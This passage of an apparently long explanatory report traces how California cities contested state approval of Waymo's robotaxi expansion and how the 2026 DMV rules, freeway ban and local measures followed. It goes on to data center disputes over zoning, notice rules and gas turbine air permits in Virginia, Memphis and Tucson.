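| City of South San Francisco | A chance to give evidence; it took no position on the expansion itself | The 2020 decision had already chosen this procedure |
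| San Mateo County | More consultation with local officials | As above |
| Los Angeles Department of Transportation | More local oversight and data, and a delay until the legislature had settled a bill on local control | These are policy questions for a rulemaking |
| San Francisco County Transportation Authority | A vote of the commissioners, expansion in steps and environmental review | The 2020 decision had settled these questions |
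| San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance | New rules first, covering emergency crews and the public | Road safety belongs to the DMV, and new rules to a rulemaking |

San Mateo County also weakened its own case by writing that Waymo had held no conversations with county leaders or staff. It then corrected itself, saying that Waymo had met three county supervisors and the county executive. Supporters of the expansion included groups for disabled people, cyclists and businesses. One of them, the American Council of the Blind, thought the commission should start writing safety and accessibility standards when it approved the expansion.

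CPUC staff approved the request on 1 March, six weeks after Waymo had filed it, effective the same day. The approval also allowed paid rides on freeways, although Waymo had so far tested on San Francisco's freeways only with a safety driver, according to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024). Peter Finn, a regional leader of the Teamsters union, questioned how carefully the CPUC had checked the request. He told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo had issued its first software recall less than a month before the approval, after two of its cars hit a pickup truck being towed in Phoenix.

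Four of the protesters asked the commissioners to review the staff's decision, which they upheld on 20 June. Los Angeles then applied for a rehearing, arguing that the CPUC should at least have waited for San Francisco's lawsuit and for a federal safety investigation of Waymo. The CPUC replied in October that no court had suspended its robotaxi program and that the federal investigators had not withdrawn Waymo's authority to operate. It added that the 2020 decision applied everywhere "in California", so the agency did not have to hold a new proceeding for each locality.

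Because of this last point, a city has few grounds for protest when robotaxis first arrive. Los Angeles has very different streets from San Francisco, but the staff could not have considered a protest based on those differences, because it would have been about road safety or policy. They directed such objections to the commission's rulemaking on passenger carriers, which had been open since December 2012 and had no deadline for new rules.

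### A bill to give cities control

Los Angeles wanted the CPUC to wait for Senate Bill 915, by Dave Cortese, a state senator from San José. It would have let cities of at least 250,000 people require their own robotaxi permits, cap fleets and restrict hours of service. San Francisco had asked the CPUC to impose similar limits.

The industry objected that each city would write different rules, and that a car might have to obey several sets on one trip. This objection is strong on the Peninsula, where a ride from San Francisco to Sunnyvale can pass through about a dozen cities, and a cap or curfew in one could make the whole route impractical. The population threshold addressed much of this objection, since San Francisco was the only city on that route large enough to qualify. But the threshold also excluded cities like South San Francisco, so most Peninsula cities would have gained nothing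 from the bill.

The bill failed in the legislature's transportation committee, which did not want local regulation to replace the state's, and Cortese withdrew it in the summer of 2024. The committee's position would have been more convincing if it had come with an order to the CPUC to deal with the concerns its members had acknowledged.

### The Court of Appeal upholds Waymo's permit

In November 2024, San Francisco's lawyers told the Court of Appeal that "there are no guardrails" on Waymo's service (Atkins 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*). On 14 January 2025, the court ruled for the CPUC in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* summarizes the court's reasoning.

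The judges started from a "strong presumption" that the CPUC's findings were correct. California's constitution created the commission and gave it some of the powers of a legislature and a court, so the judges deferred to it more than they would to an ordinary agency. They would reverse it only if "no reasonable person could reach the conclusions it did". San Francisco therefore could not win just by showing that limits on Waymo would have been wiser.

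The city mainly argued that the commission had looked after passengers and neglected everyone else on the street. The court said the commission had chosen in its 2020 decision to concentrate on passengers because the DMV was already responsible for whether the cars drove safely and knew far more about it. The court added that nobody had challenged that decision and that the commission did not have to reopen it when Waymo applied.

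San Francisco also argued that such a controversial permit needed a fuller procedure than an advice letter. The judges called this an "uphill battle" because the commission may generally choose its own procedures and had chosen the advice letter in its 2020 decision.

Finally, the city disputed the finding that Waymo had a good safety record. The court thought the finding reasonable because Waymo's driverless cars had been in few incidents, most of them minor. According to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025), the judges criticized an "extrapolated number" the city used to argue that the cars crashed more often than average human drivers, because it came from limited data and ignored factors such as whether the human drivers were in rural areas. This appears to be the injury rate that the city had projected from two collisions, and the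 judges were right to reject it. They also held that isolated traffic violations did not disqualify Waymo, because the CPUC denies or revokes permits only for "repeated or egregious violations".

The city should have left that figure out, because its strongest evidence was about cars that blocked fire engines and buses without hitting anything. Having few collisions is good evidence that a car avoids them, but weak evidence of how often it gets in the way of an ambulance.

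Seven months later, a case about payments for rooftop solar power changed how judges review the CPUC. In *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that courts must use their own judgment about what the laws governing the commission mean. Courts had previously upheld any reading by the commission that had a reasonable relation to the law's purpose and wording. The state's attorney general argued that the commission's place in the constitution justified special treatment, but the justices noted that the same constitution lets the legislature decide how courts review the commission. The new standard covers transportation, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's summary, *California Supreme Court Strikes Down Highly Deferential Standard of Review*.

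San Francisco might have had a better chance under this standard with its argument that the law on charter carriers obliges the CPUC to protect everyone on the street. Judges would now have to decide for themselves whether the statute means that. But the California Supreme Court kept narrower review for rules that an agency makes using lawmaking power delegated by the legislature. The CPUC describes its 2020 policy as an exercise of that power, so the city could still have lost.

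### Why the 2020 decision mattered most

The CPUC answered almost every objection after 2022 by pointing to the rules it had adopted in November 2020, when few San Franciscans had seen a car driving with nobody in it.

The city's transportation agencies, the SFMTA and SFCTA, did object at the time. In their *Application of San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency and San Francisco County Transportation* (2020), filed that December, they asked for a rehearing on environmental review, predicting more traffic and emissions and warning of effects on public transit and emergency access. But they did not ask for safety conditions, and they assured the commission that the changes they requested would not affect the companies' duties. The court's remark that nobody had challenged the 2020 decision is therefore fair about safety, but it leaves out this application.

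The CPUC refused the rehearing in May 2021. Its *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046 and Denying Rehearing* (2021) states that adopting rules does not itself put cars on the road, and that any later effects were "far too speculative" to study. San Francisco had no evidence of those effects in 2021 because the cars had not arrived. By the time it had evidence in 2023, the commission treated the rules as settled for any company that met them.

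The agencies won one concession in 2021. They had suggested treating the program as a temporary phase for gathering information, and the CPUC agreed to call it Phase I. It said it intended to start Phase II within three years of the first permit, using the data from Phase I. Cities could then raise environmental review again, and the commission would discuss whether to set targets or rules. This was the best answer anyone had offered to the timing problem, because it would have reopened the rules after people had seen the cars in use.

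The commission issued the first permits in February 2022, so Phase II was due by February 2025. In May 2025, its staff approved Waymo's expansion to San José and more of the Peninsula, still under Phase I, according to a CPUC letter (2025). The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) relied on the 2020 decision again in August 2026. San Francisco's agencies had won a promise to reconsider, but companies could keep expanding if the commission was late. A rule against expanding under Phase I permits after three years would have given the commission and the companies a reason to meet the deadline.

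Nobody protested the 2025 expansion, and 23 letters supported it. Local officials may have become more comfortable with Waymo. They had also seen the CPUC reject all five protests in 2024 and the Court of Appeal uphold the first permit, so they had little reason to think another protest would succeed.

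## 2025 and 2026: robotaxis spread and cities seek rules of their own

By November 2026, Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's cities still had no say in whether the cars came, but that year the state gave local police and fire departments some new powers over the cars already on their streets. The main powers took effect on July 1, three days before Waymo's cars jammed traffic in San Francisco on the Fourth of July.

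### What the state's new rules give local officials

The DMV adopted the rules on 28 April 2026. The table follows California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and a summary by the law firm Covington:

| Situation | What local officials can do | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A driverless car breaks a traffic law | A police officer sends the company a notice of noncompliance | Respond within 72 hours |
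| A crew at an emergency needs the company's help | Call the company, or use a voice link in the car | Answer within 30 seconds |
| An incident makes an area unsafe | An emergency official marks off the area in an electronic message | Direct its cars to leave within two minutes, and keep others out until the incident ends |

San Francisco complained in 2023 that police could not cite an empty car for a moving violation. Since 1 July 2026, police can send a notice, but it carries no fine and is mainly a record the DMV can use in decisions about a company's permit. The DMV may also restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars stay in an emergency zone.

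The rules also address the shortage of data by requiring companies to report their mileage, their collisions and the occasions when a car gets stuck. San Francisco spent most of 2023 asking for these figures so that it could study them before each expansion, but under the rules companies send them to the DMV. Applicants must also write a safety case, which presents evidence on at least 14 areas of safety, and the DMV must evaluate it. Earlier federal guidance only encouraged companies to publish their own assessments.

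When public safety requires it, the DMV can now limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it operates. Cities can't set these limits, so San Francisco would now have to ask the DMV to let the fleet grow in steps, as the city proposed in 2023. A fire chief can clear a block during a fire but can't limit how many robotaxis drive there afterward. The rules didn't change the CPUC's separate requirements.

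Even these powers may not last. Covington reports that the Teamsters union has vowed to sue over the rules, which also allow driverless trucks in the state. It also reports that some of the design requirements may encroach on federal authority. Congress is considering a bill to override state and local rules.

### A blackout and a holiday crowd

The worst failure came on 20 December 2025, before the rules existed, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. At a hearing described in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), city officials said Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services,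 delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

San Francisco had warned of almost exactly this in its 2023 application for a rehearing, which the CPUC denied.

Waymo was also hard to reach. The city's dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the locations of stalled cars directly to Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whose number few cities' emergency managers could count on having. He sent five messages in three hours, Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports.

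The 2026 rules directly address the hotline delays, since a wait of 53 minutes is more than a hundred times the new limit. The emergency zones would probably have helped less. An order to leave within two minutes suits a fire on one block, where the cars can still drive away. In December, the cars had stalled at dark intersections across much of the city and couldn't have obeyed such an order.

On the Fourth of July, more than 100,000 people came into San Francisco for the fireworks, and several Waymo cars ran out of battery in the traffic and had to wait for tow trucks. The DMV's existing rules require companies to give first responders a way to override a car and move it by hand. But ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from Lurie to the state's transportation secretary saying that these overrides reportedly "did not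 work as designed". The letter blamed Waymo and gaps in state oversight for much of the disruption. The city was partly responsible too, since its own transit agency apologized for half-mile lines for buses that day.

The hotline rule is easier to check before an emergency than the override rule. A regulator can time a call to the hotline at any time. Without a large drill, it is much harder to establish whether an override works when dozens of cars are stuck in a crowd, and the Fourth of July was in effect the first such drill.

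### What San Francisco asked for next

Lurie asked the state for overrides that work, more openness from companies before, during and after big events, and proof that their cars can handle large incidents. This was a change for a mayor who had promoted Waymo. Some residents wanted the cars off the streets during big events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transportation technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that this could work in the short term but not permanently, because a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons.

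*Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported that within two weeks Lurie stood beside Congressman Kevin Mullin outside a fire station as Mullin proposed federal standards. The proposal includes a hotline staffed at all hours and a two-minute deadline for obeying emergency zones. It largely mirrors California's rules, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). It would therefore help most in cities in states without such rules. On the Fourth of July, San Francisco already had a hotline rule and emergency zones, and Lurie's request for proof of readiness goes well beyond them.

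The city's supervisors looked for a measure they could pass themselves. Connie Chan was preparing a fee for when a driverless car impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) calls this a fine, but Chan called it a "cost recovery fee". The wording may matter in court because California's constitution bars cities from regulating what the legislature has assigned to the CPUC, and charging for firefighters' time looks less like regulation than penalizing bad driving does. In July 2026 the city attorney was still drafting the measure, which Chan's office hoped would take effect before the end of the year.

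The fire department described to the same reporter the kind of incident the fee would cover. Engines had come nose to nose with a Waymo that detected the siren and stopped where it was. Crews can scan a code on the car to report that it is in the way, which the department's Mariano Elias said "does work at times". The department had 31 internal incident reports, but Elias gave no period for them, so they can't be compared with the more than 75 it had collected by September 2023.

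A state bill, SB 1246, proposed much larger sums. A resolution drafted for the Los Angeles City Council (2026) in support of the bill lists civil penalties of up to $10,000, payable to the local government, for each car that obstructs an emergency operation. The bill also called for monthly public reports on stoppages and response times. The penalties would compensate cities and give companies a reason to prevent further obstructions, but the state would still decide on permits.

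### Airports, streets and charging lots

San Francisco has more control on land it owns. Its airport gave Waymo a pilot permit with three phases, according to the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Takes Key Step Toward Launching Waymo at SFO*. Waymo first tests its cars with a human driver, then runs them empty or with only Waymo and airport employees aboard, and finally carries paying passengers. This resembles the staged expansion that the city's agencies asked the CPUC to impose in 2023. At the airport, the city needed only Waymo's agreement, and Waymo wanted the business.

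San Francisco used the same power for the opposite purpose when it let Waymo onto Market Street, its main thoroughfare, much of which it had closed to private cars. In April 2025 Mayor Lurie announced that Waymo could operate there as part of a plan to revive downtown, and the City of San Francisco said passenger service might begin that summer. Four groups that campaign for cyclists, pedestrians, transit riders and children's safety denounced the decision the same day, in a statement published as Streetsblog SF's *Advocates Denounce Mayor Lurie’s Decision to Allow Waymo on Market Street* (2025). This time the groups were opposing a decision made by their own mayor, not by the state.

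San Francisco allowed robotaxis in the two places where it had final authority, gradually at the airport and over local objections on Market Street. Critics of local control tend to assume that cities would use it to keep robotaxis out, and these two decisions are counterexamples.

Land use gives the city a third kind of control, because robotaxis need somewhere to park and charge. In 2022 Mayor London Breed proposed letting companies add charging for their fleets at public charging stations with little review. Aaron Peskin, who had sponsored the surveillance ordinance, got the proposal's text reversed. As a result, Mission Local reported in August 2023, fleet operators would have to apply for a conditional use permit, which the city grants or refuses case by case. By then, the Board of Supervisors had rejected one charging lot and approved another only after the Teamsters agreed to it.

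These permits give a city little influence over the cars, because a company can charge them in a suburb and drive them in. 48 Hills' *What the city can still do to control the rogue robotaxis*, an opinion piece by an opponent of the expansion, conceded that the limit on charging "might be a modest brake". A city can set conditions on a charging lot to deal with noise or traffic at the gate, but using them to regulate what a car does at a fire across town would be odd and might well lead to a lawsuit.

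### San Diego asks and Minneapolis legislates

San Diego went through the state's process before it passed its resolution. In January 2026, the board of its transit agency urged the legislature and the governor to restore local control, including a right for communities to vote on whether driverless cars may operate. The board also decided to file protests with both state agencies, Times of San Diego (2026) reported. In August, Waymo received final approval to start service in the city, according to *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026).

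On 14 September, the San Diego city council unanimously urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). San Francisco's agencies had asked for much less in 2023. The resolution before the council also supported Mullin's bill and protections for workers, according to KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026). Thousands of people in the city drive taxis, ride-hailing cars or delivery vehicles for a living. Giraudet (2026), in *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*, describes the resolution as a request for local control over the deployment of both artificial intelligence and driverless cars.

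None of this bound the state or Waymo. The council of California's second-largest city was unanimously asking for a power that would have been most useful a month earlier. Los Angeles was asking for it too. In *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rubio-Cornejo (2025) had recommended that its council support bills giving cities priority in the decision. If the legislature changes its mind, it will probably be because several large cities want the same thing, so the resolutions may help.

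Minnesota legislators from both parties agreed in spring 2026 that the state needed rules for driverless cars, but they could not agree on the rules and passed none. That left cities to act, though it was unclear whether they had the authority, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026). Waymo had been testing in the Minneapolis area since the previous winter with people at the wheel and had not yet carried customers. Unlike San Francisco, Minneapolis therefore had the chance to decide before deployment.

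The Minneapolis City Council passed an ordinance requiring a human safety monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car from October 2027. The monitor would have had to hold a driver's license and earn at least the minimum wage. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reported that on 15 October, seven of the council's 13 members voted to override him, two short of the nine needed.

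Frey's office had called the ordinance "a back door ban" and warned that it would tempt the state to preempt the city, MPR News reported. Both claims are plausible. A company that has to pay someone to sit in each car has much less reason to build a self-driving one, and Texas already forbids cities to regulate driverless cars at all. The ordinance's supporters talked mostly about protecting thousands of driving jobs, but they had a better argument in safety. A licensed person in a stalled car could drive it out of an ambulance's way, and San Francisco's stalled cars had nobody in them to do that in December 2025. A rule written to protect jobs covers every trip, though the stalls that block ambulances are rare.

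The same week, neighboring St. Paul told its planning commission to study driverless cars and suggest rules on safety, data and workers. The study doesn't commit the city to anything, but it should leave the council better informed than Minneapolis's was and give the state less to strike down. The commission has to finish it before Waymo starts taking passengers.

### California bans Waymo from its freeways

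The strictest limit on Waymo in California came from the DMV. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban became public six days later, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

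Waymo had had trouble with construction zones before. In May, seven of its cars had entered freeway work lanes by driving between the cones. The company stopped freeway rides and filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, then resumed the rides later in the year. The DMV concluded from the November incidents that the fixes had not worked. Waymo called the November incidents "largely isolated" and pointed out that the one on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It still suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, so a California permit decision also changed its service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

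The DMV acted more quickly than it had in 2023, when it suspended Cruise only after a car had dragged a pedestrian. This time it acted on incidents in which nobody was hurt, the kind of evidence that the CPUC had dismissed as anecdotes when San Francisco offered it. It also limited the ban to the roads where the incidents happened, a targeted restriction of the sort the April rules authorize.

Before the cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. In July, Lurie had asked for similar proof that they could handle events and disasters in the city. Waymo's rides continued as normal on ordinary streets, where the December stalls and the July gridlock had happened. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego's transport officials saw the ban, and an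 incident at one of the city's trolley stations, as further reason for local control. The ban could equally support state control, since the state regulator had the power, the evidence and the will to act, and no single city could have closed a freeway system to Waymo.

### Crash rates and blocked ambulances

The best argument against letting cities refuse robotaxis is that the cars seem to hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published in November 2026, covered the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Waymo found its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It also claims 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Potter.

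In 2023 the two sides were arguing over two collisions in 1.9 million miles. The record now covers more than 140 times that distance. San Francisco cited a national average in 2023 of 80 injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have injured about 216 people over the longer distance, and an 82% reduction would have spared roughly 175 of them. This estimate is crude because it assumes that each crash injures the same number of people and that every robotaxi trip replaces a car trip. Still, a city that keeps robotaxis out for several years should expect some residents to get hurt as a result.

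These numbers have less independent support than they appear to. Streetsblog California (2025) points out that the studies favoring Waymo, including one released by a Swiss insurance company in 2024, rely on data that Waymo provided. Outside analysts can correct a bad comparison, but they can't fill gaps in the data. But companies must also report crashes to federal regulators, and it would take a large error to erase an 82% difference. It is reasonable to believe that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, while doubting the exact figure.

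Cities reply that crash rates leave out the harm they complain about most, which is robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews. The ambulance that lost 40 minutes in December 2025 was not in a crash, so the delay would not have counted against Waymo. SFMTA had objected in its 2023 request for a rehearing that the permit did not require Waymo to report any data on such incidents. Mission Local made the same point that August, while granting that the cars drove well and their passengers were fine. Even a bad human driver who strays into a fire scene will usually move when a firefighter shouts.

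On an ordinary day this reply does not outweigh the crash data. The known cases of robotaxis holding up emergency crews number in the dozens over several years, few if any have led to a proven injury, and human drivers block ambulances too. The reply is much stronger for disasters. Cars that run the same software can all fail together, while human drivers make their mistakes one at a time, and an average over 270 million mostly uneventful miles is weak evidence of how the cars would perform after an earthquake. Mullin told KQED that the technology was "remarkable in normal conditions" and that his concern was abnormal ones.

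The two kinds of evidence support different rules. The crash data weigh against a citywide ban, and against a requirement like Minneapolis's that would amount to one. But they don't weigh against keeping a fleet at its current size until the company shows, in a drill with the local fire department, that it can clear stalled cars during a power outage. Pausing expansion for a few months would lead to far fewer additional injuries than a ban would. A city could only request such a pause under the 2026 rules, though the DMV could order one.

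## Up to 2025: data centers meet zoning hearings and permit conditions

A town that doesn't want a data center usually has more power to stop it than San Francisco has over a robotaxi fleet, which the city can only ask a state agency to hold back. A data center developer needs land, and the local government normally decides what can be built on it. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, said in Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* that only local governments can really refuse a data center, and that they evaluate one the same way they would a Walmart.

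*Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) explains that no single federal law covers where data centers may go. Developers instead collect approvals under ordinary rules on land, electricity, water and air pollution. Residents have a lot of influence over some of these approvals and almost none over others.

### The steps of an approval

The order varies from place to place, and several steps often run at once, but a large project typically goes through these:

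| Step | Who decides | What residents and their local government can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Land option and confidentiality agreement | Landowner, developer and sometimes local officials | Refuse to sell, if the land is public |
| 2. Application for a rezoning or special permit | The developer files it | Read the plans and organize |
| 3. Staff report | Planning staff, who only advise | Send comments |
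| 4. Planning hearing | Planning commission, which usually only recommends | Speak |
| 5. Elected vote | City council or county board | Refuse or set conditions; neighbors can sue afterward |
| 6. Tax incentives | State legislature, and local government for its own taxes | Refuse local tax breaks |
| 7. Power and water agreements | State utility commission and the utilities | Testify; sometimes refuse city water |
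| 8. Air permit | State or local environmental agency | Comment, appeal or sue; the agency can set limits |

A land option gives the developer the right to buy a site later at an agreed price, so it can seek approval before paying for the land. In a confidentiality agreement, officials promise not to reveal the company's name or plans. Companies want secrecy so that landowners don't raise prices and rivals don't learn the locations of planned sites. But residents who don't know which company is involved can't look up how it has behaved elsewhere.

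Secrecy can continue well past the first step. In June 2025, supervisors in Pima County, Arizona, rezoned 290 acres for a data center and agreed to sell the land for nearly $21 million, although the operator was still to "be announced in the future", the Arizona Daily Star reported. Tax incentives can also be hard to trace. Scott cites the advocacy group Good Jobs First, which found that 36 states specifically subsidize data centers, but only 11 disclose which companies receive the subsidies.

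A court can halt a project if officials approve it with too much secrecy. In Botetourt County, Virginia, the board voted 5–0 in June 2025 to approve an agreement with Google's developer. A neighbor sued in November 2026, alleging that the board had added the agreement to its agenda during the meeting and approved it without discussion after a closed session. Three weeks later a judge halted construction and ordered a public hearing, according to All Virginia News' *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County* (2026). The board can still reapprove the agreement after the hearing.

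Communities have the most control over a project when elected officials vote on it, but some projects never need a vote. If the zoning code already lists data centers as a permitted use, a developer can build "by right". Planning staff check that the plans follow the code, and no elected body votes on the project or can attach new conditions to its approval. Residents then have their best chance to object when the council writes the code, perhaps years before anyone proposes a building. Urbana, Ohio, ended by-right approval for data centers by reversing its zoning amendment. Lewis's *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals* reported in September 2026 that the Virginia county's board had unanimously made the same choice. By then the county had spent years in a dispute over a project that did need a vote.

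### Prince William County loses its approval over a newspaper notice

The Prince William Digital Gateway would have put as many as 37 data centers on about 1,760 acres near Manassas National Battlefield Park. Landowners interested in selling to developers approached county supervisors in late 2020, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). In November 2022 the board changed the county's long-range plan to allow data centers there. Two companies, QTS and Compass Datacenters, then sought three rezonings of the land, which the county had zoned for farming.

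The county's planning commission and its planning staff both recommended refusing all three rezonings. Judge Raphael (2026), writing for Virginia's Court of Appeals in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley*, recounts that the board's meeting began on 12 December 2023 and lasted 27 hours, including more than 17 hours of public comment. In the early morning the developers handed in revised conditions, which the staff said they could not vet thoroughly before the vote. A motion to refuse the rezonings failed on a 4–4 tie. A motion to approve them then passed 4–3, with one abstention.

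Virginia law at the time required a county to publish two newspaper notices at least six days apart before such a hearing. A county clerk had asked the Washington Post to run the first notice on 28 November but did not confirm the order by the newspaper's deadline, so it did not run. The county ran notices on 2, 5 and 9 December instead. It also did not let the public see the proposed ordinances until 7 December, five days before the hearing. When the meeting opened, supervisor Robert Weir proposed postponing the hearing until the county had given proper notice, and the board rejected the proposal 5–3.

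Neighbors and a homeowners' association sued within the 30 days that Virginia allows. They had to show that they lived close to the site and that the project would harm them in ways it would not harm the general public. One kept 25 beehives, another had two noise-sensitive polo horses, and a third feared the noise would upset her autistic son. A judge voided the rezonings in August 2025, and the Court of Appeals unanimously agreed on 31 March 2026. The county and Compass gave up in April. QTS withdrew the last appeal on 2 July and ended the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

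The neighbors won only on procedure. In an earlier case, most of them had argued that the supervisors had a legal duty to "listen to and consider" what people said at the hearing before the 2022 vote, but the Court of Appeals rejected that claim. Virginia law therefore guaranteed residents notice and a chance to speak but did not require the board to consider what they said, which is close to Arnstein's description of consultation as a ritual. The state legislature has since loosened the notice rule. *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Williams Mullen, notes that a 2025 amendment removed the six-day gap. The notices of 2 and 5 December would probably satisfy the new timing rule.

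The ruling canceled the old board's vote, but the county could still have published proper notices and voted again. It didn't, largely because of elections. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation told Northern Virginia Magazine that voters had removed the supervisors who supported the project, and that the new board would not have approved it. The lawsuit or the elections alone probably would not have been enough, since the old board could have approved the project again and a new board can't easily take back a valid rezoning.

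The dispute was expensive for the county as well as the developers. The American Battlefield Trust, one of the groups that sued, says the county spent nearly $2 million on its defense. The board now refuses large projects earlier. In July 2026 it unanimously rejected a change to the county plan that would have opened the way for another project of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

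### Memphis residents fight over gas turbines

In Memphis, Tennessee, the dispute was over air pollution rather than zoning. In June 2024 the local chamber of commerce announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build a supercomputer in the city to train its chatbot, Grok. The company soon began installing gas turbines at the data center, known as Colossus, to generate its own electricity. Such turbines emit nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog.

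Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* gives a timeline by lawyers for xAI's opponents. In August 2024 the lawyers asked the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, for any permits covering xAI's site, and it had none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs in April showed 35. After the mayor said only 15 were running, the lawyers commissioned thermal images, which showed more than 30 running.

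Officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. A lawyer for the opponents replied that turbines had no such exemption, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported. The city's utility said it had no authority over turbine permits and had to serve any customer in its territory, according to the Tri-State Defender.

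Hundreds of people attended the health department's hearing in April 2025, and everyone who commented opposed the permit. On 17 June the law center, acting for the civil rights group NAACP, gave xAI the 60 days' notice that the federal Clean Air Act requires before a private lawsuit. According to the law center, the company then removed every turbine its application did not cover. On 2 July the department approved a permit for the other 15.

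The permit lists potential emissions of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year but does not require continuous monitoring, according to *Primary documents*, an online collection of records on the dispute. Without it, people outside the company will find it harder to tell whether it stays within its limits. xAI said its emission controls would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", WREG reported. Opponents appealed to the local air pollution board, which heard seven hours of argument in December 2025 and dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to settle.

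By then xAI was also generating power nearby in Southaven, Mississippi, where an affiliate had bought a former power plant in July 2025 to supply a second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines there would need no permits, because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than 12 months. By April 2026 the site had at least 27 turbines, according to a complaint the NAACP filed that month. The group estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026).

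That is about 63 tons per turbine, compared with about 6 under the Memphis permit. The Mississippi figure is an estimate by the company's opponents, and the turbines may differ in size. Even so, the tenfold gap suggests that the pollution controls a permit can require matter much more than the number of turbines.

The US Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. In March, Mississippi approved 41 turbines at Southaven, three weeks after a hearing at which nobody spoke in favor. In June, the Justice Department intervened in the NAACP's lawsuit on xAI's side, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security, according to *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026). In October, a federal judge refused requests to end the case, first from the government and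 then from xAI. She accepted that the Mississippi regulator had told xAI its position but held that this did not bind the court. The NAACP seeks pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

The right to sue was valuable to residents because the agencies that should have enforced the law had decided that it did not apply, though a company can reasonably complain when a court penalizes it for doing what its regulator allowed. The threat of a lawsuit appears to have led xAI to remove about 20 turbines in Memphis, which no hearing had done. By then xAI had run dozens of turbines for months, and the threat did not stop it from using more across the state line, where Shelby County has no authority.

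### Project Blue leaves Tucson and changes its cooling

In June 2025, Pima County rezoned land just outside Tucson for a data center called Project Blue. Its developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted the city to annex the site and supply it with water. The project would have become the largest customer of both the city's water utility and the regional power company, according to the Arizona Daily Star. In a presentation to residents, Beale Infrastructure (2025) promised to spend more than $100 million on bringing reclaimed water to the area and to replace all the water the project consumed.

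On 6 August the city council voted unanimously to end negotiations and drop the annexation. Murphy reported in AZBEX, a construction news service, that Beale forecast 3,000 construction jobs, 180 long-term jobs and $10 million a year in city revenue from the first phase.

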